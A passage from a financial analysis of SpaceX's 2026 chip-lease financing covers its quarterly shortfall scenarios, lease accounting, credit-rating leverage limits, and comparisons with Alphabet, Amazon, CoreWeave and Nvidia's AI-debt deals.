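EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, is the usual measure of what a company has available to pay its lenders, though the same money also has to cover tax and new equipment. Cape Fear Advisors' calculations imply that SpaceX's second-quarter EBITDA was about $3.5 billion, which would leave the company $0.9 billion short of its debt payments each quarter.

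SpaceX earned that $3.5 billion without any of the leased chips, so this case also applies if powering them is delayed for a long time. In the table's second, more extreme case, SpaceX closes its entire AI business and relies on Starlink's operating profit, which averaged $1.1 billion a quarter in 2025.

| Each quarter | Earnings | Existing debt payments | Lease rent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
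| Anthropic leaves and the leased chips earn nothing | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| SpaceX has no AI business | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.3 billion |

SpaceX will probably start 2027 with around $50 billion in cash and securities, after setting aside the 15% upfront payment on the chips. This assumes that it spends what it has forecast for the fourth quarter and that its operations bring in $5 billion to $10 billion. That money could cover the first shortfall for longer than the lease lasts, or the second for about four years, by which time SpaceX would have paid most of the rent.

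The real results could be better or worse. Revenue from Starlink and launches has grown by a third since the second quarter, which would help. But SpaceX now has more data centres and staff to pay for, and it might have trouble closing the AI business quickly without breaking contracts. Both cases assume that SpaceX stops expanding immediately.

A delay in powering the chips would, on its own, be much easier to survive. If half the equipment sat idle for six months, SpaceX would pay about $3.2 billion of rent on it and lose about $9 billion of revenue, if it could have rented those chips out at Google's price. That would hurt SpaceX's shareholders, but the company could still pay its lenders.

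### The cash may not last

All of this depends on SpaceX still having the $50 billion when trouble starts. In *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation*, the investment bank William Blair forecasts EBITDA of $47.3 billion for 2027, up from $19.5 billion in 2026. Even if SpaceX earned at that rate from January 2027, spending $37.5 billion a quarter, the middle of its forecast for late 2026, would use up its cash before the end of June unless it raised more.

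SpaceX plans to spend even faster. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that reaching Musk's target of 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would cost at least $225 billion that year, of which the lessor would pay $43.6 billion. Even if SpaceX used all its cash and the earnings William Blair forecasts, it would still need to raise about $90 billion to cover the rest and its debt payments, not counting any spending on rockets and satellites.

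SpaceX will probably build less than that. Musk's revenue forecasts have also become much more ambitious. In August he expected revenue of $1 trillion in 2030, and in October he predicted that it would reach an annual rate of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In the September quarter, the annual rate was $58 billion. Lenders would be unwise to rely on the October forecast, since Musk introduced his finance chief right after it with the words "on that crazy note".

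In August, Cape Fear Advisors counted about $430 billion of spending that SpaceX had planned through 2030, but only about $75 billion of cash that could go to any of those projects. The lease can pay only for chips and related equipment. It frees up cash that SpaceX would otherwise have spent on those chips, but if SpaceX uses that cash to order more of them, the lease makes the company bigger without making it safer.

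### Is the lease "off balance sheet"?

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that the deal was meant to keep the liabilities for the chips off SpaceX's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, the signed lease almost certainly won't keep them off for long.

The US standard on leases, known as ASC 842, has five tests. If a lease meets any one of them, it is a finance lease, and the user records the equipment as an asset and the future payments as a debt-like liability. This lease appears to meet at least three:

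- SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum, so it is reasonably certain to do so.
- The payments, adjusted for interest, add up to substantially all of the equipment's price.
- The lease lasts for most of the equipment's useful life, if that life is about six years.

The other two tests are whether ownership passes automatically at the end of the lease and whether the equipment is too specialized for the lessor to use for anything else. SpaceX doesn't need to meet either.

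The company's own wording suggests the same. Miller reports that it announced a "master finance lease" in October. The December filing doesn't settle the question, and Second Order by TKN expects the annual report to answer it.

In the unlikely event that SpaceX's accountants concluded that this was an ordinary operating lease, it would still go on the balance sheet. Since 2019, US public companies have had to record nearly all leases longer than a year. An operating lease liability usually appears on a separate line from debt, so it can be easier to overlook.

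"Off balance sheet" is accurate in two narrower senses, the first of which is temporary. SpaceX won't record the liability until it can use the equipment, so its accounts for the end of 2026 should show almost none of the $43.6 billion. The notes to the accounts should describe the commitment, but anyone who looks only at the debt total will miss it. If deliveries go as planned, the full amount will appear by the end of June 2027.

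The second is legal. Apollo's vehicle owes the notes, and SpaceX owes the vehicle rent. If accountants decide that SpaceX controls the vehicle, SpaceX would have to include it in its own accounts, where the notes would replace a lease liability of about the same size. SpaceX could control the vehicle without owning it if SpaceX makes the important decisions about the chips and bears most of the risk.

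The Valor leases are already on SpaceX's balance sheet, recorded as failed sale-leasebacks. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. If the rental is really a finance lease, US accounting rules don't treat the deal as a sale, so the company keeps the equipment on its books and records the investor's cash as a loan. Apollo's vehicle will apparently buy the new chips directly from suppliers, so SpaceX may never own them to sell, but its liability should be similar either way.

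A finance lease improves some widely quoted figures. The $43.6 billion that the lessor pays for chips won't count as SpaceX's capital spending, because SpaceX doesn't spend that cash when it receives the chips. Its quarterly capital spending in 2027 could therefore look modest while it adds chips at a record rate. EBITDA would also be about $12 billion a year higher than under an operating lease, because rent would reduce EBITDA, while the depreciation and interest that SpaceX would record under a finance lease are left out of it.

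Rating agencies normally count finance leases as debt, even when another entity issued the notes that fund them. None of the three agencies that rate SpaceX appears to have published how it treats this lease, but they are very unlikely to ignore a liability larger than all of SpaceX's existing debt.

### What would lower the credit ratings

All three agencies gave SpaceX investment-grade ratings on 18 June, each with a stable outlook, according to Reuters.

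| Agency | Rating | Steps down to junk |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB | Two |
| Moody's | Baa1 | Three |
| Fitch | BBB+ | Three |

Some investors thought these ratings were too high. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, complained that the agencies were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for things that hadn't happened yet, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Euronews reports that Moody's itself saw a governance risk in Musk's voting control, which limits the board's independence and leaves the company heavily reliant on him.

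The business has also changed since June. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Moody's rated SpaceX as a telecommunications company because Starlink supplied most of its revenue and earnings. By September, AI supplied 52% of the revenue. Moody's expected AI to grow and cited $75 billion of contracts with Anthropic and Google as evidence of its potential, although both customers can leave early. A company that earns most of its money from AI rentals is riskier than one that relies on 12 million internet subscribers, even if it earns more.

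Fitch and S&P have given more precise conditions based on leverage, which is debt divided by yearly EBITDA. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Fitch could downgrade SpaceX if leverage stayed above 2.5. In June, Fitch expected leverage of 1.7 for 2026 and 1.9 for 2027. S&P expected leverage to stay below 2 and noted that SpaceX had committed to issue new shares if leverage approached 3.

Fitch could downgrade SpaceX even if the company follows its own leverage policy. Management aims for leverage between 2 and 3, according to Asianet Newsable, and Fitch's limit for the current rating is 2.5. A one-step downgrade would leave SpaceX at BBB, still investment grade, but would probably make its next large borrowing more expensive.

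The agencies also relied on SpaceX being able to cut its spending. S&P counted $495 billion of capital spending from 2026 to 2028 and judged that about half was discretionary. Fitch listed a "willingness to curtail investment to preserve credit metrics" among its conditions for an upgrade. Cape Fear Advisors argues that borrowing to buy chips undermines this flexibility, because it turns spending that SpaceX could have stopped into payments it has to make.

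The argument is right, but its effect is limited because the leased equipment costs about a fifth of the spending that S&P considered discretionary. SpaceX could still cut most of the rest. The agencies' assumption about Musk seems more doubtful. On a call in October, he responded to fears of an AI slump by raising his targets. His finance chief, Johnsen, said on the same call that he was confident of keeping an investment-grade rating, and the prospectus describes that as an aim, but neither statement is a promise to noteholders.

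A merger with Tesla would change all these calculations. In its quarterly report, SpaceX lists the evaluation of such a merger as an uncertainty. Tesla's earnings could reduce leverage, but creditors would also be exposed to the car business.

### Leverage with the lease included

SpaceX had $38.0 billion of debt in September. The full lease would raise that to $81.6 billion, about three and a half times what it owed at the end of 2025. Whether this looks alarming depends on which earnings figure the debt is compared with and whether the company's cash is subtracted from the debt first.

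Gross leverage counts all of a company's debt, while net leverage first subtracts its cash and securities. A print shop that owes $1 million and has $900,000 in the bank has net debt of $100,000 and could repay most of what it owes tomorrow. But if it has already promised the $900,000 to a builder, the gross figure is a better guide to how much debt it will have next year.

On September's figures, SpaceX's cash and securities exceeded its debt by about $52 billion, so it had no net debt. If the full lease had been in place and SpaceX had made the upfront payments, its debt and cash would have been almost equal. The same calculation for the end of 2026, after the fourth quarter's spending, gives net debt of around $32 billion. The table uses that amount for net leverage.

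| Yearly EBITDA | Gross leverage without the lease | Gross leverage with the lease | Net leverage with the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.8 billion, a figure S&P used in August | 3.9 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| $14.0 billion, four times the second quarter | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| $19.5 billion, William Blair's forecast for 2026 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| $47.3 billion, William Blair's forecast for 2027 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

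The first two rows update Cape Fear Advisors' calculations from October, which used June's debt and a $40 billion loan. These rows are too pessimistic for 2027 because they compare debt that SpaceX will take on that year with earnings from before its computing business grew rapidly. The last row assumes that earnings more than double in a year and that SpaceX borrows nothing else.

With $81.6 billion of gross debt, SpaceX would need EBITDA of about $32.6 billion a year to stay within Fitch's limit of 2.5 times EBITDA. That is two-thirds more than William Blair's forecast for 2026 but well below its forecast for 2027. If the 2027 forecast includes Anthropic's original fee of $15 billion a year, losing that income would bring SpaceX almost exactly to the limit.

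S&P subtracts cash from debt, and by its measure SpaceX had no debt in June. This makes S&P's test easier to pass for now, even though S&P gave SpaceX the lowest of the three ratings. The advantage shrinks as SpaceX spends its cash, and if the cash ran out in 2027, gross and net leverage would be the same.

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX could borrow about $12 billion before reaching Fitch's limit, less than a third of the $40 billion loan. That estimate is probably too low. Cape Fear worked backward from Fitch's forecast that leverage would be 1.9 in 2027, and assumed that SpaceX's debt would stay at June's level. But Fitch expected leverage to rise from 2026 to 2027 even as earnings grew, so it must have expected SpaceX to borrow more. On William Blair's forecast for 2027, debt could reach $118 billion before leverage passed 2.5, which would leave about $37 billion of room after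 the lease.

That still isn't enough for SpaceX's plans. If it needed to raise $90 billion in 2027 and could borrow only $37 billion without passing Fitch's limit, it would have to cover the other $53 billion by selling shares or spending less. Selling shares at a high price would dilute existing shareholders only slightly. SpaceX had about 13.6 billion shares in October, so raising $53 billion at the June listing price of $135 would increase the number by less than 3%. At half that price, the increase would be under 6%.

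SpaceX's ability to sell shares is probably the strongest protection its creditors have, because few borrowers can raise so much money by giving up so little of the company. But although S&P records a commitment to issue shares, noteholders may not have a right to enforce it. Musk controls the company, and he might be reluctant to have it issue shares after a steep fall in the price, when creditors would most want it to.

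## The wider borrowing for AI in autumn 2026

SpaceX's notes went on sale to investors who had just bought a great deal of other AI debt. Two weeks earlier, between 29 October and 5 November, four companies had raised $50 billion and €15 billion for data centres, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, borrowed much more cheaply than SpaceX that autumn, while smaller computing companies mostly paid more. The rates depended mainly on whose money lenders expected to be repaid with.

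### How Alphabet and Amazon borrow

Alphabet opened a euro bond sale on 2 November. It sought €6 billion in seven parts and drew more than €17 billion of orders, according to Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026). It had already sold €9 billion of bonds in May, and its latest quarterly report showed it had issued $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

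Ten days later, Alphabet priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. They run for two to thirty years and yield between 2.5% and 5.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Early orders came to about US$5 billion, although this included orders from the banks arranging the sale, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026).

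A large borrower can reach more investors by borrowing in many currencies. An American fund that already owns as much Alphabet debt as its rules allow can't buy more, but an insurer in Singapore may own none. Singapore yields are low mostly because interest rates there are lower, so if Alphabet exchanges the money for dollars and protects itself against currency changes, its cost is close to what it would pay at home.

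The Hong Kong bonds allow a rough comparison with SpaceX's notes, because Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar and its interest rates tend to follow American ones. Alphabet's five-year Hong Kong bond yielded 4.70%. A week later, investors charged SpaceX about 3.5 percentage points more on the largest part of its notes.

Amazon's first sterling bonds, sold on 9 September, raised £4.25 billion, slightly more than expected, according to Bahceli's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. They mature in three, six, twelve and nineteen years. Final orders were £10.65 billion, and yields ranged from about 5.2% to 6.7%, according to Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026). The banks first proposed spreads over British government bonds of about 0.7 percentage points for the three-year bonds and 1.1 for the nineteen-year bonds, according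 to The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026). Buyers of SpaceX's A3 notes received a spread more than three times the 1.1 points proposed for Amazon's longest bonds.

On 1 December, the day SpaceX signed its lease, Amazon priced $13 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares if the share price rises far enough. The bonds pay only 0.75% a year until January 2030, which investors accept for the chance to profit from the shares. They can convert at about $341 a share, 30% above the 1 December price, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*.

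Amazon pays 0.75% interest, but it is also spending about $1.39 billion on contracts to limit how much conversion would dilute its other shareholders. That leaves it with about $11.6 billion, and it has to repay $13 billion. Including the contracts, the borrowing costs Amazon roughly 4.5% a year, and more if its shares rise above the level the contracts cover.

Amazon said it would use the money from its bond sale for general purposes, including repaying debt and spending on AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026). Buyers of ordinary Alphabet or Amazon bonds have no claim on particular chips. They don't need to know which chips their money buys, because repayment depends on the company's whole business.

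Even these companies found it harder to borrow as the year went on. Amazon paid 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points extra on the longest bonds in its $25 billion sale in July, and Bank of America wrote that "Investors are pushing back", according to Fortune (2026). The bank counted orders at 2.5 times the amount on offer, while SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) puts the ratio at 1.6. Both can be right, because orders peaked near $62 billion and fell to about $41 billion after the banks lowered the spread.

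Amazon told its underwriters in July that it planned no more debt in 2026, according to *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sterling bonds followed two months later. Amazon may have meant only ordinary dollar bonds, in which case it has kept to that plan so far.

Alphabet also tried to reassure investors when it sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in August. It said it would sell bonds in the US market twice a year, probably to calm fears of a flood of new debt, according to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). Orders reached about $115 billion, but Dina (2026) notes in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* that Alphabet still had to pay higher yields.

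### Three sources of repayment

Alphabet can repay its bonds from the profits of a huge business. This kind of borrowing is the simplest way to pay for AI equipment and usually the cheapest, but few companies can do it on this scale.

A weaker company can borrow against a strong customer's contract, because lenders may rely more on the customer's payments than on the borrower's own finances. CoreWeave did something similar in March 2026, when it arranged an $8.5 billion loan secured by the equipment that serves Meta. The loan is mostly non-recourse, so if the payments and the equipment don't cover the debt, the lenders generally can't pursue the rest of CoreWeave's business.

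Those lenders still depend on CoreWeave to keep the computers running. A customer that rents computing can usually withhold payment or leave if the service doesn't work. Lenders therefore bear some of the risk of running the data centre, as well as the small risk that Meta can't pay.

In SpaceX's lease, as in many contract-backed loans, a separate vehicle owns the chips. But SpaceX, like Meta, both uses the chips and promises the payments. The hell-or-high-water clause makes that promise firmer than an ordinary computing customer's, although SpaceX has a weaker credit rating than Meta.

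SpaceX also rents computing to a large customer, Anthropic, but it could not borrow against Anthropic's payments on good terms. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, and no sensible lender would make a five-year loan against three months of guaranteed income. Musk presented the short notice period as an advantage, but it meant SpaceX had to borrow on its own credit.

This helps explain why Semafor called SpaceX an "in-betweener". In June, it borrowed at close to a technology giant's rate. Its bonds due in 2031 paid 5.35%, less than half a percentage point above the 4.875% on the 2031 notes that Alphabet sold in August (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026). By November, the SpaceX bonds yielded about 7.2%, and the company was using a structure that lets lenders take the chips if it fails. But SpaceX could still make the promise itself, which startups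 often can't do convincingly.

Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for other companies, was helping to finance chips for two of those startups in October. It had begun selling $42 billion of senior secured bonds for Anthropic's chips, while Blackstone led another $18 billion of subordinated debt and provided half of it, according to 华尔街见闻's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！* (2026). That $60 billion package is larger than SpaceX's, which can be called the largest GPU financing only because Broadcom's chips aren't GPUs. Broadcom was also arranging financing for OpenAI's chips, which The Wall Street Journal put at more than $50 billion. Bloomberg reported that no formal process had started and that the next stage might be about $30 billion.

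Oracle came closest to copying SpaceX. It was discussing a deal with Apollo and Goldman Sachs in which outside investors would fund a separate company to buy chips and lease them to Oracle. The reported aim was to limit Oracle's own borrowing and so control its debt costs. The arrangement calls for the same caution as SpaceX's "off balance sheet" lease, because Oracle would still have to pay the rent.

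Ehsan (2026), in *SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle All Want Billions in AI Chip Debt*, argues that the chips will be obsolete before the loans mature. This criticism is too strong for SpaceX's lease, because SpaceX will have repaid half of the debt on each batch after about two and a half years, and older chips can still earn money after better ones appear. It applies more strongly to debt that leaves a large balance due at the end.

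### What other borrowers pay

The table compares SpaceX's lease with other financing from 2026. Most of the figures on smaller companies come from Cape Fear Advisors, which takes them from company filings.

| Borrower | Amount | Yearly rate | Repayment | What lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, August notes due 2031 | $3.5 billion | 4.875% | All at the end | Alphabet |
| Amazon, convertible bonds | $13 billion | 0.75%, or about 4.5% with hedging | All at the end, in January 2030 | Amazon |
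| CoreWeave, March loan | $8.5 billion | 7% | Not disclosed in these accounts | Meta's contract and the equipment |
| SpaceX, lease | About $43.6 billion | 8.28% | 19 quarterly installments | SpaceX and the chips |
| CoreWeave, loan known as DDTL 5.0 | Not disclosed in these accounts | 9% | Monthly until May 2031 | CoreWeave and the equipment |
| CoreWeave, August loan | $2.6 billion | 11% | Monthly until July 2031 | CoreWeave and the chips |
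| Fermi, equipment loans | Not disclosed in these accounts | 12.3% to 16.9% | Not disclosed in these accounts | Turbines and other power equipment |

CoreWeave's three loans show the effect of a good customer most clearly, because CoreWeave runs the equipment in all of them. Lenders charged two to four percentage points less when they relied on Meta's contract than when CoreWeave guaranteed the debt, even though a guarantee normally makes a loan cheaper.

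Fermi is at the other extreme. It is developing a power and data-centre campus whose only prospective tenant has signed a non-binding letter of intent. Its lenders have equipment they can seize, as SpaceX's do, but that collateral alone hasn't made its debt cheap, and Fermi is paying up to 16.9%.

At 7%, SpaceX would pay about $1.4 billion less interest over the life of the lease, and at 11% it would pay about $3 billion more. Part of that $1.4 billion reflects timing rather than the difference between SpaceX and Meta. CoreWeave agreed its Meta loan in March, and investors became much warier of AI debt between June and November. By November, a lender might have wanted 8% for the same loan, which would remove most of the gap.

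CoreWeave's percentages are effective rates, which include a loan's fees, spread over the life of the loan. SpaceX's 8.28% is the rate in the lease, so any fees SpaceX pays separately would make its true cost higher. SpaceX also borrowed at least five times as much as CoreWeave did in March, which probably raised its rate.

CoreWeave priced a $4.3 billion loan in early December at three points above a benchmark. That margin is smaller than the 3.5 points on SpaceX's A3 notes, even though CoreWeave has a junk rating. Lenders could have been relying on a strong customer's contract rather than on CoreWeave's own credit. The two margins also use different benchmarks, so a half-point difference isn't very meaningful.

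Core Scientific's bridge loan is an example of the terms lenders ask for when they want to be repaid quickly. The data-centre company arranged to borrow $1.125 billion and has drawn $925 million. The loan lasts 364 days, and its interest margin rises in three steps from 3.5 to 4.75 percentage points. If Core Scientific raises new money from shares, debt or asset sales, it has to repay the lenders first. It can't draw the last $200 million unless its market value is at least $3 billion, so the money could be unavailable when the company most needs it.

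CoreWeave's first chip loan, from July 2023, cost 15% a year. Its later loans are cheaper, which fits the idea that investors charge more for unfamiliar debt and less as they get to know it. But CoreWeave was a much smaller company in 2023, so its growth probably explains some of the drop.

### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

On 10 August, Nvidia announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to make such loans easier to arrange. Outside investors are supposed to provide the money, with computing equipment as collateral. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he approached only six firms and none refused (Gillespie, 2026).

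The $500 billion is a target. IT-Online reports that the six firms had signed memorandums of understanding, which set out an intention to work together and usually don't oblige anyone to lend. 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), a reconstruction of the announcement, finds that the parties had signed no deals at the time and that it is unclear where the round number came from. Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo had been working on the debt for months with little progress before Huang decided to announce it publicly. They learned that the other three firms were joining only a few days before the announcement.

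According to the same account, Huang wanted to show Nvidia's shareholders that customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for chips. Nvidia also wants to depend less on the largest cloud companies, many of which are designing their own chips. Campbell, in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, also reads the figure as a signal to the market about how Nvidia's role was changing.

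Nvidia has reportedly offered to guarantee up to 25% of the chips' resale value. Suppose this means Nvidia promises a lender at least a quarter of the original price. If chips that cost $1 billion later sold for $130 million, Nvidia would pay the lender $120 million. If all $500 billion were spent on chips that became worthless, Nvidia could owe up to $125 billion. That is only about 2% of its $5.5 trillion market value, but Nvidia would have to pay when demand for its chips had collapsed and its shares were worth much less.

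A guarantee of this kind would give SpaceX's noteholders little protection. If chips lose 40% of their value a year, a $1 billion batch is worth $360 million after two years, when SpaceX still owes $492 million. The chips are still worth more than a quarter of their original price, so Nvidia would pay nothing towards the $132 million shortfall. After three years it would pay $34 million. The guarantee would help much more with a loan that has a large balance due at the end, or with a true lease in which the lessor takes back the chips.

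Nvidia supports some smaller customers in other ways. It has offered ZanKore, which is borrowing $3.1 billion in Indonesia, a contract to cover unsold computing capacity. But the terms were unfinished, and the banks missed their October target for selling the loan to other lenders. Nvidia was also due to provide $1.0 billion to the cloud company Nscale around 16 November, but by early December Cape Fear Advisors had found no confirmation that it had done so.

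#### Is the money going in a circle?

Nvidia probably also owns a small part of SpaceX. xAI named Nvidia as an investor in a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, and xAI's owners received SpaceX shares when the companies merged a month later. Earlier press reports put Nvidia's planned investment at up to $2 billion. If Nvidia invested the full $2 billion and kept the shares, its stake was worth roughly $3 billion at SpaceX's listing price, which is less than 0.2% of the company.

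Critics call arrangements like this circular because a chip maker invests in a customer, which then uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. Each step may be legitimate, but the sales can make demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to raise all the money elsewhere. If the customer fails, the chip maker can lose its investment and future sales, and may also have to pay out on any guarantee it has given. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent heavily to its customers during the 1990s telecoms boom and took large losses when many of them collapsed.

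Like Nvidia, Amazon is investing in one of its own customers. It agreed to put as much as $50 billion into OpenAI, a major buyer of its cloud services, according to IFR.

Nvidia replies to such doubts that AI has moved "from research into production" and that data centres can now attract long-term investors as other productive infrastructure does. Car and aircraft makers have also helped customers find finance for decades, and no one took this to mean that the cars and planes had no real buyers. The stronger argument in Nvidia's defence is that outside investors supply most of the money and can refuse to lend or invest. They have less reason than Nvidia to overstate the figures, although a resale guarantee would make them less careful.

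The criticism is weak in SpaceX's case. A $2 billion investment would pay for about 4% of the leased equipment, and Nvidia apparently made it a year before the first delivery. Noteholders and SpaceX are paying for the rest. The criticism applies better to a startup that could buy few chips without its supplier's help. SpaceX is indirectly exposed to that problem because its largest customer, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose purchases Nvidia wants others to finance.

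#### Does Nvidia's platform back the lease?

No public document shows a connection between the SpaceX lease and the platform. An observer could reasonably suspect one, because Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR are in both groups. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the filings leave open whether the lease is the platform's first deal.

There is slightly more evidence against the lease being a platform deal than for it. If Nvidia had guaranteed part of the chips' value, the sellers of the notes would have had strong reason to tell investors, who were demanding over 8%, but no account of the sale mentions a guarantee. Apollo also promoted "usage-linked revenue" in its August announcement, whereas SpaceX's rent doesn't depend on how much it uses the chips. However, the same firms may have applied ideas they developed for the platform to this lease. Calling it a platform deal would then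 be mostly a matter of labelling, because Nvidia wouldn't owe the noteholders anything.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

Estimates of AI borrowing differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $244 billion | Bonds from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX | 2026 to early July |
| At least $360 billion | Bonds for cloud companies, data centres and AI infrastructure | 2026 to early October |
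| More than $575 billion | All AI-related debt worldwide | 2026 to early October |
| More than $680 billion | Debt for the data-centre buildout | To October; starting date unclear |

The first total comes from The Wall Street Journal, as cited in 许's *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*. It compares with $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024. Bloomberg compiled the second total, and Adam Crook, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, compiled the third. The last is Moltzen's. Crook's total is the most useful for judging SpaceX's deal because it includes private lending as well as bonds. The largest cloud companies accounted for only about 40% of it, and other borrowers for roughly $345 billion. SpaceX's $44 billion of notes came later and would add nearly 8% to Crook's total.

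By Bloomberg's count, bonds for AI made up 5.8% of all bonds sold worldwide, up from 1.9% in 2025. Investors who bought bonds from across the market were therefore lending far more to AI companies, whether or not they had chosen to.

The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) puts borrowing by Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft alone at about $500 billion over several years.

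A forecast of borrowing in 2027 would depend on how far spending exceeds income. In the September quarter, Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $42.4 billion. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion. If both shortfalls continued at that rate for a year, the two companies would need about $175 billion from savings, shareholders or lenders. Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion from shares in the first half of 2026, so not all of this has to be debt. SpaceX could need another $90 billion if it tried to meet Musk's target for new capacity.

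Goldman Sachs has also reportedly estimated AI project finance, meaning loans to be repaid from a particular project's income, at $545 billion. The period this covers is unclear. Much of the same debt could be counted in both this figure and Crook's $575 billion, so the two shouldn't be added together. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $1.5 trillion of outside financing by 2028 gives a better sense of where borrowing is heading, though banks that hope to arrange the loans have an incentive to make high forecasts.

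### The warnings

Steven Kohlenstein, who manages bond portfolios at T. Rowe Price, warns that risk is becoming concentrated in a small group of companies that all depend on the same AI investment cycle. An investor could own Broadcom's bonds for Anthropic, SpaceX's notes and a loan to another of Anthropic's suppliers, and appear to have lent to three different borrowers. If Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, all three investments could lose value at once.

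The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of December 2025 similarly warned that closer links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses for lenders. AI borrowing has grown a great deal since then. Moltzen reports that the US Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt on companies' balance sheets. SpaceX's lease also won't appear as debt until the chips arrive.

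Some of the vehicles that hold AI equipment have a more immediate weakness because they use short-term bank loans to pay for assets on leases of 15 to 19 years. They will need new loans between 2028 and 2032, and if lenders are reluctant to lend then, a vehicle could fail even though its tenant is paying the rent. SpaceX's notes avoid this problem because the rent should repay them in full.

Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs worries that AI borrowing will raise interest rates for everyone else. AI companies will pay high rates to get their chips, and an investor who can earn 8% from SpaceX has less reason to lend to the US government at 5%. In early October, the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.31%, and the riskiest junk borrowers were paying almost ten percentage points more than the government. AI debt can't be the only cause, since the government's own borrowing also pushes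 up yields. But Privorotsky's employer earns fees from arranging AI debt, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

Bond managers also complain about how much new debt is coming. Travis King of Voya Investment Management said that nobody wants to buy as much as they can, because everyone knows more bonds are on the way. Buyers hold back some money for the next sale, so each borrower has to offer a slightly higher yield. In one week in early summer, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds rose by 0.12 percentage points, while the average for investment-grade debt rose by 0.02. These price changes support the complaint, though fund managers have an incentive to make it because they gain from higher yields on new debt.

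### The case that the debt is sound

The largest borrowers could stop building and use their operating cash to repay debt. Amazon's debt had reached $122 billion in March, up from $58 billion the previous October. Even if it has since grown to $180 billion, the company could repay it with little more than a year of operating cash flow. Alphabet's and Amazon's investors might lose money if yields rise, but either company would default only in an extreme scenario.

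Demand for the bonds also held up. Alphabet received orders for 4.6 times the amount on sale in August, and for almost three times the amount in its November euro bond sale. Higher yields helped attract those orders, so they are better evidence that companies could still borrow than that the bonds were fairly priced.

Credit default swap prices imply more danger than the ratings do. In October, the price of Oracle's swaps implied a more than 20% chance of default within five years. The same method gave more than 7% for Nvidia, which is hard to believe as a forecast because Nvidia is one of the most profitable companies in the world. Investors who own a lot of AI debt probably bought swaps on several large companies as general protection against a slump, which pushed up the prices of all those swaps.

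Loans secured on chips protect lenders in a different way, because borrowers usually put in some of their own money first and repay in under five years. If a slump came in 2029, SpaceX would already have repaid about half of what it borrowed. A slump in late 2027 would be much worse for lenders, because most of the debt from 2026 would still be outstanding and many of the data centres would only just have opened.

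The warnings are therefore most convincing for borrowers that need both a continuing boom and new loans to survive, and least so for Alphabet and Amazon. SpaceX is safer than most neoclouds because it has Starlink's earnings and can sell shares. But SpaceX's computing income comes from a few AI companies that also need investors' money, and lenders could stop lending to SpaceX and its customers at the same time.
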